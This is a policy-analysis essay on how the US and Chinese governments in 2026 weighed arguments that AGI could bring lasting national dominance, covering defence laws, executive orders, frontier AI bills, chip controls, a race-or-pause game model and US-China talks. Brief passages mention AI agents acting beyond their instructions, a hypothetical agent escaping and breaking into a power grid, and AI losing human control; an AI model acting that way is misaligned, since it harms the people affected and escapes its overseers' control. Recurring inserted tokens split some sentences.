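The law required Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reports that by 30 June no public document showed that he had done so or that the committee had met. The Pentagon does not have to announce either, so the lack of public documents is weak evidence that neither happened. In March, Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor of the Gain AI Act, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days and suggested that the committee look at competition with China.

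The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. A committee that started on time and met once a quarter would hold three or four meetings before then, while one that started in October might hold only one or two. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy members may hand the work to subordinates who settle for a report that merely satisfies the law. They add that similar committees have sometimes prompted the Pentagon to act on issues such as software and autonomous systems.

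The timetable also limits the report's effect on spending. By law, the president's budget for fiscal 2028 is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the report, so the first budget that officials could build around the finished report is for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. Committee members could share their conclusions with budget officials before the report is finished, and Congress could add money itself, but the law requires neither. The committee will expire on 31 December 2027, before fiscal 2029 begins and about five years before the median date at which respondents to the IST survey expected AGI.

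Hegseth seems to prioritise using current AI quickly. He wrote in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told senators that America has to stay ahead because AI helps its forces find targets and respond faster, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. A commander could want that advantage next year without believing anyone will ever build AGI.

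People outside the department have made the longer-run case to it. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two races, the more familiar being the one with China for economic and military supremacy. The speaker concedes that nobody is technically certain even about the range of possible futures, but argues that only a fool would be certain enough to dismiss the warnings of the people building AI. This argument supports preparing despite uncertainty, and a steering committee with no budget is about the minimum it could justify.

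### A second Great Divergence

In January 2026 the White House published the most direct official discussion of whether AI could put one country far ahead of the rest. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) is named after what historians call the Great Divergence, the period when industrialising countries pulled away from everyone else. The council asks whether to expect a second divergence if AI proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, then says that the future is uncertain and that it will concentrate on data "that can be seen and measured today".

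The council also treats AGI as "generally outside the scope" of its analysis, saying that economics has trouble dealing with it. It cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which AI that can do all human work raises economic growth to 45% a year. The other estimates the council cites assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. They include work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs, and Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements.

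Two hypothetical economies of size 100 illustrate how much this exclusion matters. Both would stop growing without AI, and only one benefits from it.

| Estimate | Effect on output | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9% to 1.6% in total | 101 to 102 |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% in total | 107 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20% to 45% in total | 120 to 145 |
| Hanson | 45% a year | About 4,100 |

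Under the first three estimates, a country would become richer, but not powerful enough to dominate an equal. Only the fourth resembles the outcome in Davidson's essay or Sytsma's model, and it depends on the kind of AI that the council set aside. The example exaggerates the gap because the other country would copy some of the technology, but copying would have to be very effective to close a gap that large.

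The council had a reasonable motive for excluding AGI, because a government economist can defend an investment figure more easily than a forecast of 45% growth. The drawback is that a government that waited for a divergence to appear in the productivity figures could learn about it decades late. The council itself explains that productivity responds to new technology after a long delay, and that much of the gain of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. It tries to avoid this delay by tracking earlier signs, such as investment, the cost of using AI, and the length of the tasks that models can complete, although these show only who is ahead and not whether the lead will last.

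The council does use the language of power, saying that the administration is preparing for American AI dominance, partly through technology exports. This is closer to Huang's argument about dependence than to a race for AGI. The council uses some of its evidence to promote policy. For example, it describes as unsurprising that the economies of members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7. The partnership dates from December 2025, so it cannot have caused that growth.

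Still, the paper shows that the president's economists knew of the idea that AGI might bring explosive growth. They called the subject important and recommended further study of it, but wrote about a different subject.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (AGORA, 2026) deals mainly with hacking. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of military and civilian government networks. The Treasury had the same deadline to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of essential services could coordinate the search for software flaws. The order also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

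The order's section on frontier models imposes duties on officials but not on companies. Agencies had 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking ability and set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is above it. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order expressly bars using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

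This arrangement could help the government spot a model that threatens banks or power grids. It is less useful for detecting the start of an intelligence explosion, because a model that greatly accelerates AI research but is unremarkable at hacking would fall below the threshold. The two abilities often go together, since both depend on programming, but the order measures only hacking.

Even the voluntary tests need staff, and the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200 under Trump, while the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had only 20 to 30 full-time employees. The order was expected to bring in about 800 cybersecurity specialists, but the fund doubted that this would make up for the losses.

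### A "decisive and enduring AI advantage"

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he promises to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Of the presidential texts discussed here, this comes closest to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. But the memorandum does not mention AGI or specify how large an advantage must be to count as decisive or how long it must last.

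Its orders are more ordinary than its promise:

- By 3 September 2026, the Pentagon had to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, and officials had to plan secure computing centres for advanced AI.
- By 3 October, agencies had to speed up the purchase of models from several suppliers, design tests for them, and start training staff.
- By the same date, they had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the best American models from theft.
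- With no deadline, the intelligence agencies had to give priority to studying foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness.

Agencies must also try to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. One of those policies is that suppliers must not be able to switch off or alter an AI system without the government's approval if the armed forces depend on it. These policies bind only companies that want to keep government business.

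Of the memorandum's provisions, the partnerships against theft best fit the dominance argument. They cover staff background checks, data centre security, and distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. A government that expected decisive power from its companies' models would have good reason to require such protection, but the memorandum lets the companies refuse it.

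It also replaces a memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) summarises the earlier text's aims as safe development, national security and international governance of AI. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties.

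### Why the directives came in June

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its model Mythos was extraordinarily good at finding security flaws, and limited access to a small group of companies. By Anthropic's count, the model found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software over the next two months. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos led the administration to speed up AI policy work already under way. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, who led the effort, and other officials met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei in April and discussed the model.

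*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) also treats April as the turning point. According to Bullock, the administration had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI for months before prominent officials changed what they said and did. The German Marshall Fund names the midterm elections as a second cause, since nearly twice as many voters viewed AI negatively as positively and some of Trump's own supporters wanted the government to vet models.

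The order's contents support the hacking explanation. Its deadlines, clearinghouse and threshold for frontier models all concern the kind of ability that Mythos had demonstrated. Officials could also check that ability by confirming whether a software flaw existed. The dominance argument offers no comparable test, and people had been making it for years without producing such an order.

Concern about America's lead weakened the order. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. According to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), he said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else. Sacks had objected to a draft that gave the government 90 days with each model, and the final order reduced this to 30. The delay may also have had a simpler reason, as Nextgov's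 *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes people who said that several chief executives could not attend.

If an American model were six months ahead of its Chinese rivals, a 90-day review before release would use up half of that lead, and a 30-day review a sixth. But the developer could keep using the model internally during the review, even to build the next one. A delay in release therefore matters much more if power comes from winning customers than if it comes from being the first to develop self-improving AI. Trump's objection fits the first view better. It also suited companies that wanted to sell their models sooner.

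Mythos is a less convincing explanation for the memorandum, which deals mostly with how the armed forces buy and use AI. Hegseth had been pressing for speed since January. The memorandum's rules for suppliers look like a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted on safety restrictions in its government contracts. In March, Hegseth moved to remove the company from military work. The Mythos demonstration may have brought the signing of the memorandum forward, but the administration had enough other reasons to write it.

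Further incidents involving AI agents in mid-2026 drew attention to the danger of systems acting beyond their instructions, but they came too late to have caused the June directives. Kingdon's idea of a focusing event better fits a company's announcement in April about its own product, although that announcement was not a disaster.

### Changing the name to super intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. According to the definition quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The president's science adviser must propose a new legal definition.

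The order therefore does not show that the government expects superintelligence in the usual sense. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes the order as an attempt to improve AI's reputation at a time when 71% of respondents to one poll wanted stricter limits on the technology.

The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. In the announcement, carried by the military news site Soldier Systems (2026), the office's head, Cameron Stanley, promises "decisive military superiority across every domain". Existing programmes will continue as before, according to the announcement, which does not mention the steering committee on which the office's head has a seat.

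### The frontier AI bills

Congress has been considering rules that would apply directly to AI companies. On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump's order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. By comparison, the Council of Economic Advisers estimates that training a single model, xAI's Grok 4, cost about $490 million in 2025.

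Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into smaller bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, appeared on 23 July. It would make developers of the most capable models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. One of its sponsors, Representative Erin Houchin, said that separate state laws would make America fall behind China. Like Trump in May, she cited competition with China as a reason for less regulation.

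By early December there were three major proposals, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, as Trahan has revised it, sets no binding federal safety standards.
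- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, which is what Trump's order refused to do.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

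The revised FRONTIER Act is stronger than the July version, which relied on publication and outside reviewers. The incidents of mid-2026, public hostility to AI and the Democrats' victory in November may have contributed to the change.

All three bills respond to the fear that AI will cause serious harm or escape control. Someone who accepted only the dominance argument would hesitate to support the SAFE AI Act's limit on growth unless China accepted one too. The bills therefore show that long-run arguments about AI have gained support in Congress, but they don't show that the argument about power between states has.

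### How much the long-run argument changed

The table separates what the government has committed to from what officials have said or studied. The last column lists reasons that might have been enough on their own, without any belief that advanced AI would bring lasting power.

| Measure | Whom it binds | New money | Other sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation | Nobody | None | None that is obvious |
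| Section 1535 | The Pentagon | None | Preparing for adversaries' new weapons, in part |
| Great Divergence paper | Nobody | None | Promoting the president's economic policy |
| Order of 2 June | Agencies | None specified | Defence against hacking |
| NSPM-11 | Agencies and their suppliers | None specified | Military usefulness and a dispute with a supplier |
| Frontier AI bills | AI companies, if Congress passes them | $100 million a year in the June draft | Protection against accidents and misuse |

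Congress and the White House have clearly heard the argument that AGI might transform the balance of power. The commission put the idea first in its advice to Congress, and the president's economists discussed explosive growth before excluding it. The evidence that officials had heard the argument is better here than for the 2022 chip controls, where much of it comes from later interviews.

There is little sign that the government as a whole believes the long-run argument about advanced AI and power between states. Officials can use the phrase "decisive and enduring" without committing to any sacrifice, and those who used it left the protection of the most valuable models to voluntary partnerships. Trump accepted a weaker check on dangerous models to preserve America's lead, but that decision also pleased the industry and avoided a quarrel. The memorandum's classified annex, which was due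 in September, might contain stronger measures.

Section 1535 is the measure most likely to have depended on a long-run argument. Concerns about hacking and drones can justify most military work on AI, but they do not explain why Congress wanted thirteen senior officials to plan for systems beyond any that now exist. The argument seems to have mattered most where acting on it cost almost nothing. Research on short-termism would predict this, and it also helps explain why the commission's expensive proposal failed.

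None of these measures is sure to last. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum after about 19 months, and a later president could replace Trump's. The steering committee will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

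## China's AI priorities and its talks with the United States

American politicians who oppose slowing down AI often argue that China would use the time to take the lead. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Whether China would slow down depends on what its leaders believe. If they think the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, they have a strong reason to race in secret, whatever agreements they sign. If they mainly want to use AI in factories and hospitals, they would lose less by accepting limits on the most advanced models.

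### What Chinese leaders have said about AGI

In April 2023 the Politburo, about two dozen top officials of the Chinese Communist Party, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing risks, according to the official summary of its meeting. Chinese writers use this phrase for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. The summary did not define it.

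Later texts focus on using AI. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software and for a strong focus on applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan, which sets a target of more than 70% adoption for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The plan also aims for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. In October 2025 the Party published its proposals for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, which repeat the AI Plus programme and call on China to seize a commanding position in industrial applications of AI.

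These adoption targets concern how widely people use AI, so a country could meet them with models a year behind the American ones, or miss them even if it built the world's first AGI.

Chinese leaders connect AI with national power. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the core engine of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. But neither statement implies a belief that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. An official in 1900 who expected electric motors to decide which countries grew rich would have said much the same about them.

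Officials have also written about losing control of AI. China's internet regulator warned in the 2025 edition of its safety framework that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

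The dominance argument also starts from an intelligence explosion, so the idea has clearly reached the Party's theorists. It is less clear whether the leadership has adopted it. Some readers took the article to be the journal's own view, and some read the Chinese term more loosely, as a burst of progress. The article did not call for slowing AI development.

In a report for CNAS, Stokes considers four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. He concludes that none is enough on its own and that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding aim of Chinese AI as it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

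### Broad adoption or a quiet race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke made the case for the first reading in The Wire China in 2025, arguing that China was not racing to AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target. When Chinese companies released models that matched Western ones, the government responded by promoting adoption. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state investment in an AGI project, and thought that American companies were using the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

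Later reporting is mostly consistent with this. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026) describes officials as focused on uses of AI that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy. According to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Brian Tse, head of the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, says Beijing sees AI as a technology like electricity or the car. He adds that recent jumps in capability and the automation of AI research have pushed the subject up the government's agenda.

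There is also some evidence for the opposite reading. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from before mid-2024, describes a Chinese push towards AGI and warns that the United States and its allies lack the means to monitor Chinese programmes in enough detail. Chinese companies have been more open about their aims. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The Chinese lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, whose impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That would matter for the dominance argument, which depends mostly on what happens after AI reaches human level.

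A company's ambition is weak evidence of what the state wants, even in China. Alibaba has a commercial reason to talk about superintelligence, because such talk appeals to the investors and engineers it needs. Evidence of the state's aims would have to come from its budgets or orders.

The spending figures are inconclusive. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of reporting by The New York Times, says that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In 2025 the Chinese government and state banks committed hundreds of billions more. American private investment came to $285 billion that year. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says this was roughly 23 times the Chinese figure, which would make Chinese private investment about $12 billion.

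Public money therefore matters far more in China, and the government could redirect it to a crash programme. Xi alluded to this power in February 2026, when he visited a technology park outside Beijing and praised the state's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. But the technology he saw there included a robotic hand threading a needle. The city offers companies in the park free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, a small fraction of what training one frontier model can cost. This looks like support for many companies rather than preparation for one decisive project.

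China's shortage of chips makes it harder to tell whether Beijing prioritises adopting AI over building AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. A government that wanted AGI but could not get the hardware might also emphasise factories and robots, because it can win there. Beijing's response to offers of more compute is a better test of its priorities.

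### What the chip controls taught Beijing

The United States has offered China H200 chips, but the Chinese government has held up most of them. If Chinese leaders had believed that a race to AGI would be over in two or three years, they should have wanted all of those chips immediately, even if this hurt Huawei's sales. They accepted less compute now in the hope of depending less on the United States later, which makes sense only if they expect the competition to last a long time.

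The Fudan researchers attribute the reluctance partly to the American conditions on the sales, which they say raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. They write that accepting the terms could also have looked like recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. They think China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers unstable. Fudan is a state university, so its paper is better evidence of what people in Chinese policy circles are willing to say in public than of private deliberations. Still, Trump gave a similar explanation after the May summit, saying that China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

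China wanted to make its own chips before the US export controls, and had set itself targets for doing so as early as 2015. The controls probably made this goal urgent. Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips in large numbers for as long as they could, but after 2022 they had to plan for the possibility that the US government might change the rules at any time, as it did twice with the H20 in 2025. Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan's figures.

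The chip controls also affected how Chinese officials interpret warnings about AI safety. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, and that countries should oppose stretching the concept of national security and placing one country's security above that of others. Mint took the second point as a reference to the chip controls. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also recommended measures that would keep American hardware from China. The nationalist newspaper Global Times saw a "hidden agenda", according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). Chen's list of six risks from AI, published the same month, began with the danger that hostile forces could use foreign models to undermine the Party's rule. It also included foreign limits on technology exports.

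The suspicion is understandable, because a side gives up little in a slowdown that widens its lead. It also means that the American policy intended to allow more time for safety has made Chinese agreement on safety harder to get.

### When two states would both stop

A government that accepts the dominance argument might still want everyone to stop if it feared that nobody could control superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when this would be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

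In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A pause is a temporary halt that makes the eventual system completely safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe. Four quantities determine what each should do:

- **The winner's advantage, W,** runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
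- **The cost of catastrophe, C,** is measured against the value of a safe win. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.
- **The capability gap, Δ,** is the leader's head start.
- **Uncertainty, σ,** reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built. The larger it is, the less a head start or a sprint improves a state's chances.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

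With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equally capable states each have an even chance if they both pause or both race. If only one races, its odds rise to about 4.5 to 1, or 82%. With C at 1, a state that races against a pausing rival can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1), or about 0.57, which is more than the 0.50 it would get from a mutual pause. The table gives one state's payoff for each combination of choices, first with C at 1 and then with C at 2.

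| This state's choice | C = 1, rival pauses | C = 1, rival races | C = 2, rival pauses | C = 2, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 0.28, although a mutual pause would have given them 0.50. They could sign a treaty, but each would gain by breaking it, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

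When C is 2, a mutual pause is stable without enforcement because neither state gains by breaking it. A mutual race is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Pausing is worthwhile only for a state that is at least 79% confident that its rival will pause. When C is 4, that threshold falls to about 31%, so a state that fears catastrophe more can pause with less trust in its rival.

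With these values, a mutual pause becomes stable once C exceeds 1.59. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces that threshold to 0.81, and doubling σ while keeping W at 1 reduces it to 0.76. People who believe the dominance argument put W close to 1, so their belief makes restraint harder. A government that sees AI as something like electricity would put W much lower and would need less fear of catastrophe to accept a pause.

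A capability gap makes agreement harder in a different way. If Δ is 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states do the same. With C still at 2 and W at 1, the leader now does best to pause even if the other state races, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add to the danger. But the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it will keep to a mutual pause only if C is above about 3.6.

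China is some months behind, so this last case may be the most realistic one. It also fits Mint's report that some engineers at Chinese labs regard an existential threat as a distant concern while they are still catching up. But it doesn't fit the United States well, since the country is ahead and has not paused. Either American leaders fear catastrophe less than the example assumes, or they don't feel far enough ahead. Qian gives a reason to suspect the second in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Several people in Washington told her that America should extend its lead first and could then slow down, but none of them had a clear answer when she asked how large the lead would have to be. She argues that the obstacle is more psychological than technical, because Americans keep finding new signs that China is catching up even though evaluations have consistently put its models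 behind.

The model leaves out much of what negotiators would argue about. Each state chooses only once, so neither can resume work after seeing the other cheat. Having that option should make a pause safer to try, provided inspectors could detect cheating, but the model doesn't include inspections either. It also assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which nobody can guarantee. The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely.

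Roussel and colleagues argue that C, the perceived harm from losing control, is rising, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of safety institutes. Most of that evidence comes from the United States and Europe, so it is a weak guide to how Beijing would estimate C. The *Qiushi* article is more relevant, but one warning in a journal does not show that the government would give up a race.

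### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials had already tried to talk about AI once, in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The second round of talks never took place, but that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

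By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both sides had more to discuss. Singer expected Chinese models to soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and the Shanghai AI Lab was running its own tests for extreme risks. Singer recommended limiting talks to how to test models and warned against trading chips for promises on safety.

The two leaders agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side on AI, described a protocol of best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He said the Americans could have this conversation because they were in the lead. Trump spoke of possibly working together on guardrails.

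Beijing's account was much vaguer. Geopolitechs' *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?* (2026) notes that Chinese officials expressed general support for open, inclusive and beneficial development when reporters asked about concrete progress on AI. On 19 May, four days after Trump left, the foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue. Its statement called the leaders' exchanges constructive and said the two countries should work together on AI development and governance. It did not adopt Bessent's focus on non-state actors.

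The difference matters because "development" can include access to chips, a connection that *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, made explicit in June. *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports that the newspaper's commentary called AI a new frontier for cooperation with America. The commentary also accused some Americans of a zero-sum mentality and of turning AI into a weapon through limits on investment, chips and cloud computing. Bessent, by contrast, wanted to discuss what terrorists might do with AI.

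### What the dialogue has produced

After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents involving advanced AI, with another exchange due by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). The American fact sheet did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents would justify using it (Arab48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*, 2026).

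On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

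| Meeting | What American officials reported | What Chinese officials or state media reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and possible guardrails | Constructive exchanges and a dialogue on development and governance |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, an incident channel, and use of the term "super intelligence" | A channel for incidents, and a dialogue that would help to advance AI |
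| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, and "joint guardrails" | More communication on safety risks, with AI always under human control |

By November, the Chinese and American accounts were closer. Xi himself called for coordination against AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Global Times report taken from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The newspaper still wrote "artificial intelligence", although the White House said both countries would use a new term.

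An oral understanding about military decisions is hard to apply. A commander who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is involved in every decision, but has 36 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) predicts that the faster military adoption of AI that Trump ordered in June will push other countries to adopt it faster too.

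The incident channel could be more useful, even between governments that distrust each other. If an AI agent built by an American company escaped and broke into a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American state. A quick message would give them a reason to check before retaliating, though it would not prove that the American state was not responsible. By early December, there was little public sign that the two governments had settled how the channel would work.

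Nothing in the dialogue so far slows the development of AI. When asked in September about calls for a coordinated slowdown, Trump said America was leading and he wanted to keep it that way. At the Shenzhen summit, he rejected any form of "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The Commerce Department announced its restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies three days before Trump met Xi at the summit, and two Chinese ministries objected.

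### Why each government acted as it did

Chinese leaders have almost certainly heard the argument that the first country to reach AGI will gain lasting power, because American politicians and executives make it in public and Chinese researchers follow them closely. There is good evidence that the leaders believe a weaker claim, that AI will help decide which countries are rich and strong. There is little evidence that they believe the stronger one, and their reluctance to accept American chips suggests that they don't. Records of their private discussions might change this conclusion, but those are much harder to obtain than the recollections of former American officials.

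China would probably have promoted AI adoption anyway. Its population is shrinking and ageing, so it needs robots to replace retiring workers, and people in poor rural areas need doctors. Fear of dependence better explains the emphasis on Chinese chips. That fear is a long-run argument about power between states, and Beijing has accepted a real loss of computing power because of it. But the argument is about the power a supplier gains over its customers, as is Huang's argument for selling chips to China.

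China's policy is also long-term. AI Plus has targets ten years ahead, and the push for self-sufficiency in chips predates all the American controls. China's leaders face no competitive elections and can tell state banks where to lend, so they meet two of Jacobs's conditions for long-term investment more easily than an American president does. Their priorities are therefore better evidence of what they believe, because if they thought everything depended on reaching AGI first, few domestic obstacles would have stopped them from organising the country around that goal.

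Concern about hacking did more to prompt the talks than any forecast about power. Shortly before the May summit, Bessent described a "step change" in one large language model's ability, and both governments have reason to fear criminals using such a tool to attack banks. They could have agreed to everything they announced in 2026 without believing that AGI is near. Both have also heard the warning that AI might escape human control, and Xi repeats a mild version of it. CNA contrasts his tone with Trump's, noting in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity. Neither government has given up any capability because of the warning about losing control.

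The dialogue has lasted longer than its predecessor, which held one session and ended after a change of US president. It depends heavily on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who say they get on well, and on a trade truce that both sides have extended only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

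## States without frontier models: the European Union, Britain, Canada and South Korea

Unlike the United States and China, the European Union, Britain, Canada and South Korea have little prospect of winning a race to AGI, so they have the most to lose if an early lead brings lasting power over other states. If one of these governments believed an early lead would do this, it should be willing to take drastic action, though it might do very little if it saw no option that would work.

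The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* reports that the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from everyone else. Google DeepMind, one of the strongest labs, is based in London, but Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million.

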